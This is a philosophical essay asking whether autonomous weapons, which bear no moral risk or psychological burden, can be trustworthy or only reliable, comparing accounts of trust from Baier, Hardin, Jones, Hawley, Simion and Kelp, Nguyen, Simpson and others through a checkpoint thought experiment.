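# Can a machine that bears no moral risk or psychological burden be trustworthy, or only reliable?

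## The difference between a reliable machine and a trustworthy one

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on unlawful executions, used a similar definition in 2013. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive does too, and Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, notes that it counts a weapon as autonomous even when a human supervisor can override it. Many objections to these weapons are technical or political, such as that they may confuse civilians with fighters or make wars easier to start. Another objection is that a machine might pick out the right targets as often as a good soldier does, or more often, and still be only reliable, not trustworthy, because nothing is at stake for it when it fires carelessly or hesitates too long.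 In a related dispute in medicine, Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on a diagnostic system but cannot trust it.

Suppose a man walks towards a military checkpoint at dusk, holding something dark in one hand, and ignores a shouted order to stop. Either a soldier or an automated system with a camera and a gun guards the checkpoint, and has a few seconds to decide whether the man is an attacker. If he is deaf and holding a camera, and the soldier or system shoots him without due care, that is a careless strike, an attack on someone who should have been spared. If he is carrying a bomb, and the soldier or system waits, the people at the checkpoint die. That is excessive hesitation, holding back when action was justified, so that others come to harm.

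Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), distinguish three kinds of mistake behind wrongful killings. An empirical mistake is an error about the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun. A practical mistake is an error of execution, as when a shooter judges correctly but reacts too late, or is tired and hits the wrong person. In a moral mistake, the decider has all the facts but gives a bystander's life too little weight. Skerker and colleagues oppose autonomous weapons on principle, yet they grant that machines could make drastically fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do, so the dispute about trust does not depend on machines being inaccurate.

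### Reliability and reliance

Reliability is how often a person or a system performs correctly under stated conditions. If 1,000 people approach the checkpoint in a month and two of them are attackers, a system that never fires treats 998 people correctly but fails to stop either attacker. A single percentage would not show this, so a useful measure has to count wrong shots separately from failures to fire in time.

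Reliability and trustworthiness also trade off against each other. Heller quotes a simple targeting rule: if the camera image matches one in the database with a probability above 95%, aim and fire; otherwise, keep searching. If the engineers raise the threshold to 99%, fewer innocent people die but more attackers get through. Wood (2026) therefore points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system that strikes less reliably may be more ethical, provided it holds fire because of safeguards for civilians.

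A record of errors shows how many people the soldier or the system wrongly shot, but not whether the shots were careless, which depends on how they came about. A soldier who checked everything there was time to check and still took the camera for a gun has made a terrible mistake without being careless. With a machine, it is less clear where care would come from, unless it comes from the people who built, tested and positioned it.

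To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, regardless of why it does. The people sheltering behind the barrier rely on the soldier, and they can rely on the system in the same sense.

### What trust adds

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is the usual starting point for separating trust from reliance. Baier argued that we can rely on other people's habits or their fear of getting caught, but when we trust them we depend on their good will towards us. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, though the shopkeeper could take the same precautions from either motive.

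The difference shows when something fails. People who trust, Baier wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were counting on his regularity and not on his good will.

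Later philosophers often shortened this test to betrayal alone. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that they dropped half of her sentence. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down if the defender fails, but it would be absurd to call this betrayal. Carolyn McLeod describes a further exception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. Parents may lend a teenager the car, half expecting the worst, in the hope of teaching responsibility. If the car comes back dented, they may be disappointed without being betrayed. Allowing for such exceptions, trust is reliance on someone expected to take the truster into account, whose failure would betray the truster, or at least let them down, and not only disappoint them.

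This kind of trust does not require friendship. Baier's own examples include strangers who give directions, and enemies whom we trust not to fire when we put out a white flag. The man with the camera can therefore trust a soldier he has never met, in a limited but real sense. He expects the soldier to look before shooting, and to do so because a person is standing there. A soldier who doesn't bother to look wrongs him. If the system misclassifies him, he (or his family) will be no less angry, but they will have to direct their anger at someone other than the system. Hatherley observes that when a diagnostic system makes a fatal error, people hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Skerker and colleagues think that a soldier wounded by an autonomous weapon can reasonably resent the enemy officer who deployed it.

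Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make trust in someone well placed. Philosophers disagree about what those qualities are, and good will is only one candidate. Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the one trusted, and either can occur without the other. In the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss surveys of what officers and cadets think of military AI. Henschke points out that these attitudes don't show whether the systems deserve trust.

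Many people use these words more loosely. In *Trustworthy humans and machines*, Degli-Esposti and Arroyo quote a security engineering definition of a trustworthy component as "one that won't fail". The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whom Hatherley cites, reasons that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, then an accurate enough model is trustworthy. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people associate words like "reliable" and "capable" with performance trust and words like "sincere" and "ethical" with moral trust, and that with machines they mostly care about performance. If "trustworthy" means only that a component will not fail, a good enough checkpoint system qualifies, so the philosophical objection concerns moral trust.

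### The burden argument

The soldier at the barrier bears moral risk and psychological burden, which the system does not, and writers on the subject often confuse the two. Moral risk is the chance that a decision-maker does serious wrong and is to blame for it. Psychological burden is the fear, guilt, regret or lasting distress that a grave decision causes the person who makes it. Either can occur without the other. A callous soldier who fired without looking is fully to blame but may feel no distress. A soldier who took every care and still shot the man with the camera may be blameless and still suffer lasting distress. Skerker and colleagues use Bernard Williams's term "agent-regret" for what people feel after causing harm through no fault of their own.

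Writers disagree about whether it is bad for a weapon to bear no moral risk or psychological burden. Erich Riesen counts it as a benefit in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Bradley Strawser holds that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, and Riesen extends this principle to moral and psychological risk. He argues that culpability, guilt, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder are all bad for the person who bears them. In his view, if an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as well as a human-controlled one does, using it shifts the burden from young soldiers to commanders, manufacturers and governments, many of whom will each bear a smaller share. Simpson (2011), in *Robots, trust and war*, holds that the same absence of risk that makes robots attractive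 to send also makes them hard to trust.

The burden argument treats that absence as a disqualification. In steps:

1. Decisions to kill call for trustworthiness, and not for reliability alone.
2. Trustworthiness requires responsiveness to moral risk and psychological burden.
3. Machines have no such responsiveness.
4. Accuracy does not make up for its absence.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that no machine is trustworthy, but not that armies should keep machines away from the decision. People rely on bridges without thinking them trustworthy in the moral sense. The practical conclusion also requires premise 1, that killing is different from crossing a bridge, and premise 4, which rules out the reply that saving enough lives would outweigh whatever the machine lacks. Heyns accepted something like premise 4. He wrote that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision "even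 if it may be more accurate than humans". Heller rejects premise 4, and in a 2025 reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls it ethically problematic to refuse such weapons if they would cause fewer civilian casualties than soldiers do.

The writers who support parts of this argument don't all combine them in the same way. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Heller quotes, come close to the second premise when they object that humanitarian norms are lost when a military kills without any individual soldier bearing the responsibility psychologically. Skerker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing from rights. On their account, soldiers give up the right not to be attacked, but only to enemies who can bear duties in return, which a machine cannot do. Because each side gives the other permission to kill, each must be able to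 trust the other with that permission.

### Three readings of the second premise

Much of the disagreement comes from premise 2, because there are at least three reasons someone might think trustworthiness requires burden. Each needs different evidence, and a finding that undermines one may not affect the others.

Burden may matter because it affects how careful people are. A soldier who dreads killing a bystander double-checks before firing, and one who also dreads losing a friend does not hesitate too long. If that is why burden matters, the relevant evidence is whether people with more at stake make fewer careless strikes without hesitating more, and whether people protected by distance or shared responsibility do worse. Riesen accepts part of this in his Blog of the APA piece. He says that spreading responsibility across a drone crew might change how the pilot behaves and lead to more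 unjust killings, whereas it would not change a machine's behaviour. But he also thinks fear can make soldiers less careful, since frightened soldiers may treat civilians who carry guns for protection as combatants. Heller doubts that burden has much effect in combat, because very few soldiers in a firefight have time to contemplate what taking a life means.

On this reading, the third premise becomes an engineering question. The checkpoint needs functional responsiveness, meaning behaviour that changes correctly as the stakes change, whether or not anything is felt. A system that required stronger evidence before firing into a crowd than at an empty road would show some of it. The fourth premise also becomes doubtful, because if burden matters only because it produces care, a system that is equally careful without it lacks nothing important.

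The claim may instead be that someone who could not be burdened by killing does not understand what killing is. Skerker and colleagues hold this view. They argue that to appreciate what a life is worth to the person living it, a person must first know what their own life is worth to them, which requires a sense of their own mortality and projects whose failure would hurt. A machine, they argue, can follow a rule against killing civilians but cannot grasp that it differs in kind from a rule about matching shirts and ties. They put the machine in a worse position than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. They think a human officer and a machine would perform different actions even if both calculated the same acceptable number of civilian deaths and carried out the same strike.

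Arguments about what understanding involves bear on that question, and so do facts about minds, such as whether any machine feels anything and what people with blunted feelings can and cannot appreciate. A count of errors cannot settle it. Studies of soldiers help less than one might expect, because Skerker and colleagues admit that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion. They require the capacity to suffer over the decision, which a soldier can have without exercising it every time. Heller's remark about firefights therefore counts mainly against the claim that burden makes people careful.

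A last possibility is that burden makes a decider answerable. In the Lushenko and colleagues podcast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow says that computers are not going to be "wracked by regret", will not stand trial for war crimes, and cannot explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that even a justified killing leaves a "moral remainder", which ought to stay with the humans who decide on force. Moral risk matters more here than distress does, because a court can try a soldier who feels no remorse, while remorse does not make someone answerable for a decision they had no part in.

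The relevant evidence is legal and institutional: who had the authority, whether investigators can trace a particular death to a particular choice, and whether anyone has had to answer for one. It matters a good deal who decides. Heller insists that an autonomous weapon decides nothing. It carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so at least one human has always decided to kill and can suffer for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which he is answering, worries that such a person has approved only a type of target within some area and period. When the officer switched on the checkpoint system on Monday, she chose to fire on anyone who fitted a pattern, not specifically on the man with the camera who arrived on Thursday. Heller replies that armies have long accepted decisions of that kind. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can be dropped from a helicopter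 after a sonar contact and will home in on any submarine in range.

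## What philosophers say trustworthiness requires

The best-known philosophical accounts of trust require the trusted person to have certain motives or commitments. None of them lists guilt, fear or distress as a requirement. These accounts support the burden argument only if something that cannot be burdened also cannot have the right motives or cannot make commitments, which is easier to show on some accounts than on others.

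### Motives

In Hatherley's example, a thief who plans a burglary around a homeowner's regular hours relies on her without trusting her. Russell Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that trust also requires a belief about motives. On his account, A trusts B only if A expects B to act in a certain way and believes B will do so because B takes A's interests into account, and takes them into account because they are A's. Hardin called this encapsulated interest, since B's interests include A's.

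The man with the camera has an interest in not being shot. A soldier meets Hardin's condition if the man's survival is part of what the soldier is trying to bring about. If the soldier holds fire only because he is short of ammunition, the man lives, but would have been wrong to trust him. Hardin wrote, in a passage that Hatherley quotes, that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one built to discover his interests and try to serve them, though he might rely on it heavily. The most likely reason is that the automaton has no interests of its own that could include Hardin's. This comes close to the complaint that a machine has nothing at stake, because anyone with interests can end up worse off. But Hardin doesn't require that the soldier would feel guilty about a careless strike, or that a court could punish him for it.

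Baier's condition was good will. In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), Karen Jones added a condition about what prompts the trusted person to act. She argued that to trust someone is to be optimistic about her good will and to expect that she will be "directly and favorably moved" by knowing that you depend on her. The soldier knows that the people sheltering behind the barrier are counting on him. Jones's condition fits the deaf man only loosely, because he may not realise that anyone is aiming at him. In his case, the soldier has to be moved by the thought that whoever walks up depends on his care.

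Jones's later account of trustworthiness depends less on feeling than the word "moved" suggests. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, quotes her 2012 view that a trustworthy person treats the fact that others count on them as a reason to do what those others are counting on them to do. A soldier can act for that reason without feeling much at the time.

Jones also held that only things with wills can be trustworthy, but she counted firms and government bodies among them. She wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Given her examples, by "artificial" she probably meant organisations, not software. Her examples are still awkward for the burden argument, because a company cannot suffer. If it can still have good will, then good will does not require the capacity to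 suffer. A defender of the argument could answer that a company acts only through people who can suffer, but the checkpoint system also has engineers and officers behind it.

One kind of burden, the fear of punishment, counts against trustworthiness when it is a person's only reason for behaving well. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy. The same goes for a soldier who looks for cameras only because he fears a court martial. So if moral risk matters to good will, the reason cannot be that the threat of punishment keeps people careful. Guilt is different because a soldier who would feel guilty about shooting the man presumably already cared about him, so the guilt is a sign of good will rather than part of it.

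Ryan ties good will to feeling more closely than Jones did. He grants that programmers may give an AI system motivational states, but he holds that it cannot consciously feel the satisfaction or suffering that comes from caring. If something feels nothing, he argues, it is hard to see how anything could matter to it. This is close to premise 2 of the burden argument. His argument depends on the claim that caring requires consciousness, which isn't in Jones's definition. Ryan takes that claim from Nahmias and colleagues and adds little argument of his own.

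Onora O'Neill rejected the whole approach. As Nguyen reports, she observed that a patient may trust a doctor for being professional without expecting good will. The man at the checkpoint might likewise prefer a cold soldier who does the job properly to a kind one who panics.

### Resentment and commitment

Richard Holton moved the emotional condition from the trusted person to the truster. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), he wrote that trusting someone involves being ready to feel betrayed if they fail you and grateful if they don't. He called this a participant stance, meaning roughly that the truster treats the other as a person who can answer for what they do. His example is a climber who can grab either a companion's hand or a rope and thinks both equally reliable. Taking the hand rather than the rope is an act of trust and brings the two people a little closer.

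Holton's definition therefore depends on whether the man with the camera could fittingly resent the soldier for shooting him, not on what the soldier would feel afterwards. Resentment seems to make sense only towards someone who could have acted differently and is to blame for not doing so. If that is right, moral risk matters on Holton's account, but psychological burden doesn't.

People can resent machines. Ryan retells a story in which the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines that his robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light, although his wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down by the robot, but that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise. Ryan concludes that the trust was misplaced. But Baier's original test counted being let down as well as being betrayed, so Tavani's reaction is harder to dismiss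 than Ryan allows.

Katherine Hawley doubted that betrayal always involves trust. Judas betrayed Jesus, even though Jesus expected it and so can hardly have trusted him to be loyal. *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) bases her own account on commitments. A trusts B to do something if A believes that B has a commitment to do it and relies on B to meet that commitment. A distrusts B if A believes that B has the commitment but doesn't rely on B to meet it. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch, and you eat the leftovers. If one day there are none, you have no grounds for complaint, because your colleague never committed to feeding you. If the two of you had planned to share lunch, you could expect an apology.

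In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), Hawley argues that a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments. She is cautious about taking on more than she is competent to do, and diligent about meeting the commitments she has. Simion and Kelp emphasise in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) that her motives make no difference. A soldier who has undertaken to stop attackers and spare everyone else is trustworthy if he does both, whether out of kindness, pride or fear of prison. Psychological burden therefore matters very little on this account. An exhausted soldier who volunteers for another night at the barrier isn't being cautious in Hawley's sense, however much he dreads a mistake, because he has promised more than he can do.

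Simion and Kelp consider whether a machine, which makes no promises, might meet Hawley's condition through commitments supplied by its design. They find two problems. First, a machine would have no commitment to do what its design doesn't require. A cancer-detection system whose designers never equipped it to recognise the simplest tumours would break no commitment by missing them. Likewise, if the checkpoint system's designers never required it to tell cameras from weapons, it would break no commitment by shooting the man. Second, Hawley's condition only requires avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A self-driving car that refused every destination would meet it, but nobody would call that car trustworthy.

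### The case for reliance only

Hatherley argues that medical AI has no motivation of any kind, so it can have neither encapsulated interest nor good will, and that it cannot bear obligations. When a patient openly trusts a doctor to treat her, the doctor acquires a duty to try and is to blame if he doesn't, but nobody can sensibly blame a diagnostic program. Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise in the east.

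Neither deficit involves distress, so Hatherley can conclude that AI is reliable but not trustworthy without claiming that a doctor must suffer over a bad diagnosis. The point about blame does bring in moral risk, though. The comparison with the sun overlooks the fact that a diagnostic system, unlike the sun, is supposed to work in a certain way and can malfunction.

His worry about medicine carries over to weapons even when a person is present. A stethoscope doesn't disturb a patient's trust, because the doctor still interprets what it picks up. But if a program diagnoses better than the doctor does, the doctor ought to defer to it, and the patient then depends on the program's judgement, which the doctor passes on. Similarly, if a guard stands beside the checkpoint gun and its software is better than he is at telling cameras from weapons, he has good reason to go along with it. The approaching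 man then depends more on the software's classification than on the guard's care.

Ryan reaches the same conclusion as Hatherley by sorting theories of trust into three families. All of them involve confidence in the trusted party, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does, and Ryan accepts that people can stand in all these relations to AI. Rational accounts require nothing more and treat trust as a prediction, so Ryan classes them as accounts of reliance. He points out, following O'Neill, that people sign peace treaties with enemies whose record would never justify predicting good behaviour. Affective accounts, such as Jones's, require good will, which he thinks AI cannot have because it cannot feel. Normative accounts require someone who understands what others expect, is open to blame, and can break trust when keeping it would be wrong. Ryan's example is a friend who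 asks you to keep a secret, then tells you he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. The equivalent at the checkpoint is a soldier who can refuse his commander's order to shoot a man he can see is unarmed. Engineers could write a rule that stops a gun from firing such a shot, but it seems more natural to credit the refusal to the engineers than to the gun.

Much of this depends on how trust is defined. Ryan holds that trust requires either good will or a normative commitment, so a machine predictably fails the test. Kelp and Simion (2024) suspect in *Trustworthy AI* that philosophers doubt whether AI can be trustworthy mainly because they already accept accounts like Baier's, in which case the doubt cannot also count as evidence for those accounts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Paul Faulkner recognises a "predictive" kind of trust, which is reliance plus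 a belief that the other party will come through, and considers it genuine trust even though nobody can betray it.

Ryan also makes the practical argument that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the companies that make it, as if a car manufacturer were not responsible for a fatal crash because the software made the decision. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't show that machines are not trustworthy. He also confined his paper to narrow AI, built for limited tasks, because he regarded general AI as speculative. A wider range of abilities would not by itself answer his objection, since he thinks AI lacks feeling and responsibility.

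In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Sifakis (2026) complains that researchers judge properties such as "ethical" or "aligned" mostly by how a system behaves. He argues that trustworthy agency also requires intentional action and the ability to understand norms and take account of them. He treats whom to hold accountable as a separate, institutional question. He does not list feeling as a requirement, so one can agree with him that good behaviour is not enough without accepting premise 2.

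### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp think that machines can have obligations without having minds. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Someone is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if their disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it is as strong as possible, and the closer they come to that, the more trustworthy they are. Calling someone trustworthy without qualification means that they come close enough on the tasks that matter in the conversation, and how close is enough depends on the context. For a checkpoint guard, those tasks would include stopping attackers and sparing everyone else.

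A machine's obligations come from its function. A heart should beat at a certain rate, even though nobody blames it when it doesn't. Manufactured things have a design function, which is whatever their designers intended them to do. Many also have an etiological function, which is what earlier things of the same kind did successfully and which explains why people still make them. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. Cancer detectors exist because they find tumours, so one that misses the simplest tumours fails in its obligations even if it works exactly as its designers planned.

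Burden has no role in this account. Simion and Kelp quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we often trust people "without knowing much about the psychology of the one-trusted", and the man with the camera certainly trusts the soldier in this way.

But a weapon's function may not include sparing the man with the camera. If armies keep buying checkpoint guns because they stop attackers, and pay little attention to who else gets shot, a gun that killed him would not have failed at its function. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised this kind of objection using YouTube's recommender system, which might succeed at its job of keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that such a recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a "trustworthy gang member" by swiftly carrying out a killing his boss ordered. They add that moral norms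 apply to how people use the system but have no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

That concession makes their account much less useful to anyone defending autonomous weapons. A commander could call the gun trustworthy in the way a gang leader might call a killer trustworthy, but the burden argument concerns what we owe to the people the gun might shoot. Nyrup's own proposal fits the case better. He derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices in which it plays a role like a human's. Guarding a checkpoint under the laws of war is a practice with a norm against shooting civilians, so a gun that replaced the guard would have the same obligation. Kelp and Simion object that moral norms would then apply to factory machines too, since they have replaced human workers. Applying moral norms to a bottling machine would be strange, but it is less strange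 to apply them to a machine that has replaced someone whose job included deciding whom to shoot.

Kelp and Simion also question whether betrayal separates people from machines. They suggest that trust differs from reliance in the kind of expectation it involves. Someone who relies on a colleague's spare sandwiches predicts that they will appear, while someone who trusts the colleague to bring them thinks that he ought to. We can also think that a machine ought to work in a certain way, so perhaps it can betray us. If it can't, they argue, philosophers have to explain away the ordinary habit of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's wreck. They are right that a machine can violate a norm, but so can a failing heart, and its owner has no grounds to resent it. Violating a norm of this kind therefore doesn't seem to be enough for what Baier meant by betrayal.

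They also have a practical motive. AI already diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors do, and patients will be worse off if they refuse to trust it. That is a good reason to show patients the results, but it hardly supports one definition of trustworthiness over another.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, uses a functional notion of this kind to ask when a system remains the same system. Ferrario takes an AI system's trustworthiness to consist of the capabilities it must maintain to work correctly in its context. A retrained system is still the same system only if it has the same function, is judged by the same criteria and performs at a compatible level. If engineers update the checkpoint software overnight and it becomes much worse at recognising cameras, last month's good record belongs to a different system.

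### Trust in ropes and the ground

Nguyen thinks that philosophers have overlooked a kind of trust that we have in objects. When climbers say they trust a rope, they mean that they rely on it and have stopped thinking about whether it will hold. Nguyen calls this an unquestioning attitude, a general disposition not to question something, so it comes in degrees and can survive a moment of doubt. When the ground gives way under someone whose mind was on other things, the shock is sharper than disappointment. Nguyen compares it to feeling betrayed by one's own memory or by hands that shake, because something the person had made part of their own activity has failed. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust alongside the trust we have in people, and isn't saying that the ground deserves moral criticism.

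Trusting a machine seems to involve more than trusting its manufacturer. A climber who picks up an old rope needs to know what that particular rope has been through, and the maker's good intentions don't help with that. The makers of machine-learning systems also often don't understand how their systems work internally.

Soldiers who no longer look at the checkpoint system's screen trust the system in Nguyen's sense, whether or not it could be burdened by a mistake. A machine can easily be trusted in this sense, since even the ground can be. But for such trust to be well placed, the machine seems to need little more than reliability under the conditions at hand, and nobody disputes that a machine can have that.

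It is also unclear whether anyone should want this unquestioning attitude towards a weapon. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles, even those they have to step on. Soldiers could treat the gun similarly, relying on it while they check every target. Close checking can destroy trust between people, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone who secretly drives behind another person all the way home to make sure they go straight there. With a gun, catching a mistake seems much more important than keeping the unquestioning attitude.

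*Hinge trust* (2025) also holds that we can trust objects, our senses and our surroundings. It describes trust as a basic stance that comes before justified belief, rather than as reliance plus good will or commitment. But it doesn't address what makes someone trustworthy.

### The people and institutions behind the machine

Several writers who deny that machines can be trustworthy think that we can still trust the people around them. Ryan uses eBay as an example. Buyers rely on its website and algorithms, but they trust the company, or the people who work there, to protect them from fraud. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (Song 2023) develops this into an account of trustworthy AI. The technology has to be reliable, and the people and institutions involved have to be trustworthy, which for Song means having good will. If both conditions hold, we can and should trust the whole network.

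On Song's view, the man at the checkpoint would be trusting the engineers who tested the system, the officer who switched it on and the army that gave her the rules. The engineers and the officer can feel guilt and stand trial. So someone who accepts Song's view could still say that a network is trustworthy only if somebody in it bears moral risk for each death, which is a stronger condition than Song's own.

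Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, defends a similar view of medicine and does stress that somebody has to be answerable for each decision. Beger also describes how this can break down when the doctor remains formally responsible but the system steers her attention and narrows her options, until it is unclear who should answer for the outcome.

Kelp and Simion point out that a network can treat people unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. The checkpoint's engineers might have tested the gun on thousands of volunteers, all of whom could hear a shouted order. If the software treats a failure to stop as evidence of an attack, the gun will kill deaf people more often than others, even though no one wished them harm. Song could reply that engineers who forgot about deaf people weren't trustworthy. But then trustworthiness requires more than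 good will, and someone has to be responsible for checking how the parts work together.

### Four dimensions of trust

Wood thinks trustworthiness has no single scale, so it is a mistake to ask simply whether one system is more trustworthy than another. He builds on the work of Malle and Ullman, who identified four dimensions of trust in their 2021 research. Two concern performance (being reliable and capable) and two concern morality (being sincere and ethical). Asking whether you can trust a person therefore means asking up to four questions at once.

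The answers can differ for the same weapon. If the checkpoint gun can hit a running attacker, it is capable, but if it can do so only in daylight and dry weather, it isn't very reliable. It might also hit the attacker every time, in all weathers, without taking account of the people standing behind the attacker. The legal principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so a weapon must sometimes hold fire when it could easily hit its target. This is why, as Wood points out, a weapon that strikes less reliably can be more ethical, though not if it holds fire only because its lens is dirty.

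Wood adds that the same drone may be trustworthy for one mission but not another. An army fighting an equally strong enemy might value a highly lethal drone, while peacekeepers might find it deeply untrustworthy because it is so unlikely to help them.

Malle and Ullman's findings show what people mean by trust, but they can't establish which kind of trust a decision to kill requires. In Wood's examples, the moral words seem to apply to the machine because of the people who design and use it. "Ethical" describes safeguards that designers put in, and those safeguards can show that the soldiers who deploy the weapon are sincere about obeying the laws of war. The four dimensions don't include burden, although someone could still argue that only a being capable of guilt can be sincere or ethical.

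Wood proposes that soldiers begin by treating opaque autonomous systems somewhat as handlers treat dogs, and take responsibility for what the systems do. The comparison also helps test premise 2. A guard dog can feel fear and pain, yet no court tries it for attacking the wrong person, and Ryan says that a dog that tears up the sofa disappoints its owner without betraying him. If Ryan is right, the capacity to suffer is not enough to make something trustworthy, and moral risk must be at least part of what does.

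| Account | Can a machine qualify? | Does burden matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardin | No, because it has no interests that could include ours | Only in that the trusted person must have interests; guilt is not required |
| Baier and Jones | Only if it can have good will | Not by definition; guilt may be a sign of good will, while fear of punishment is not |
| Holton | Only if we could fittingly resent it | Moral risk seems to matter, distress does not |
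| Hawley | Doubtful, because it makes no commitments | No |
| Hatherley | No, because it has no motives and cannot bear obligations | Moral risk matters through blame, distress does not |
| Ryan | No | Yes, both the capacity to feel and openness to blame |
| Simion and Kelp | Yes, if it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its function | No |
| Nyrup | Yes, if it meets the norms of the role it plays | No |
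| Nguyen | Yes, as a rope can | No |
| Song | Only as a reliable part of a trustworthy network | Not for the machine; possibly for the people in the network |
| Wood, using Malle and Ullman | Yes for performance; for moral trust, through its safeguards and the people who use it | Not directly |

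## Whether civilians and soldiers could trust robots in war

If trust in a weapon is trust in the people around it, it matters whether those people are there. In *Robots, Trust and War* (2011), Simpson imagines a government sending an army made up wholly or mostly of autonomous robots to fight insurgents who live among civilians. He argues that this army would struggle to win, because civilians would have no good reason to trust either the robots or the government that sent them. Simpson has experience of such wars, having served as a Royal Marines officer in Northern Ireland, Baghdad and Helmand, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's page *Tom Simpson*.

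### Why civilians would have to trust the robots

Insurgents are usually weaker than the army they fight, so they hide among the population and attack by surprise. The army has to win what military manuals call hearts and minds, because better weapons don't decide a war like that. For Simpson, this means winning civilians' trust. A villager who knows where a bomb is buried takes a large risk if she tells a patrol. She needs to believe that the army will eventually defeat the insurgents and that it won't shell her street because of what she said.

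Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, Simpson separates predictive trust, which he regards as mere reliance, from normative trust, which involves expecting others to take you into account. The villager can trust patrols predictively in the mornings if she has noticed that they never open fire before noon. She trusts them normatively if she expects them to hold fire because her children are in the street.

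Simpson accepts that people can deserve normative trust for several reasons, including long-term self-interest, affection and a sense of owing something to the truster. But he thinks the most important and wide-ranging form of it rests on good character. By this he means at least a stable disposition to value certain things, and the competence to act sensibly in light of them. Good character is useful because it covers situations nobody foresaw. The villager can't list in advance everything the patrol mustn't do, but she doesn't need to if the soldiers care about the right things.

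Simpson argues that robots cannot act from such a motive. They follow rules, and rules have perverse results in cases that the people who wrote them didn't think of. If the checkpoint gun fires on anyone who crosses a painted line after a warning, it will fire on a small child chasing a ball. If a soldier did this, we would call it a dreadful failure of judgement. Simpson thinks it would usually be foolish to trust someone without good evidence that they have the right attitude, and civilians could have no such evidence about a robot.

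In *Objections to Simpson's argument in "Robots, Trust and War"* (2019), Lord accepts for the sake of argument that armies need to win hearts and minds. But he cites a study of Afghanistan by Egnell, who found a "staggering lack of empirical evidence" for this approach. If Egnell is right, a robot army that nobody trusted might still win. That would weaken Simpson's military conclusion, but not his claim that civilians could not rationally trust the robots.

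### A robot good enough to trust

Engineers may one day build robots that act from good character, but Simpson thinks this would defeat the purpose of sending them. People could form a relationship with a robot that acted from motives, care about it and hold it responsible, and it would matter morally as a human soldier does. Governments want robots so that soldiers don't have to die, but if robots need good character to deserve civilians' trust, a government that sent trustworthy ones would in effect be sending soldiers.

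Robert Sparrow made a similar point about punishment in 2007, as Simpson and Müller (2016) explain in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. We could punish a machine for a war crime only if it could suffer and have its desires frustrated. The life of such a machine would probably have moral value, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would have no moral advantage.

Simpson's dilemma assumes that whatever makes a robot trustworthy also makes its life valuable, but a robot might have the first quality without the second. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers could eventually build military robots that are sensitive to the moral considerations in their work and respond to criticism and blame. Such robots would not be moral patients (things we can wrong by harming them), because they would feel no pain and would be autonomous only within one domain. Lord argues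 that a robot that could be loyal within one limited relationship, and could value little else, would have some moral status but less than a soldier, so sending it in a soldier's place would still put less at risk.

Whether Simpson's dilemma works depends on the second premise of the burden argument, that trustworthiness requires the capacity to suffer over a killing. If that premise is true, every trustworthy robot can suffer, and a government that sends one to war exposes someone to harm. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore has to accept most of the dilemma. But if treating other people's dependence as a reason for action is enough for trustworthiness, as Karen Jones argues in her later account, a robot might be trustworthy without having a life that can go badly.

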